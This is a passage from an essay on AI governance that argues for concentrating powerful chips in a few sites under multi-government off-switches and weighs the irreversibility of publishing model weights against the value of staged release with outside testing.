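Keeping the most powerful chips in a few known sites preserves more choices than letting them spread. A government can let them spread later, but gathering them up again would be slow and would meet resistance. That is a good reason to concentrate them early, if the sites are safe from a takeover.

Whoever controls the sites could refuse to give up that control. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes an international organisation to control computing resources, with off-switches to protect against anyone seizing power. This resembles the 1946 idea of spreading the plants among countries. If several governments can each shut the sites down, concentration remains reversible and each has some reason to trust the others. They would have less reason if only one government had a switch, because they would be relying on a promise it could break at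 any time.

#### Publishing a model

Customers gain the most when a release of model weights cannot be undone, because the developer cannot later take the model away from them. Airbnb can keep its version of Qwen whatever Alibaba decides, while businesses lost access to Fable 5 within hours. A developer can offer some of the same assurance by contract, for example by promising a year's notice before it withdraws a model, but a government order would override the contract.

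That assurance is worth having when the model adds little to what people can already download, because releasing it creates little danger that anyone would later need to undo. When a model is much better than every open one at hacking or at helping someone make a biological weapon, a trial period on the developer's own servers, with outside tests, is worth a few months of uncertainty for customers.
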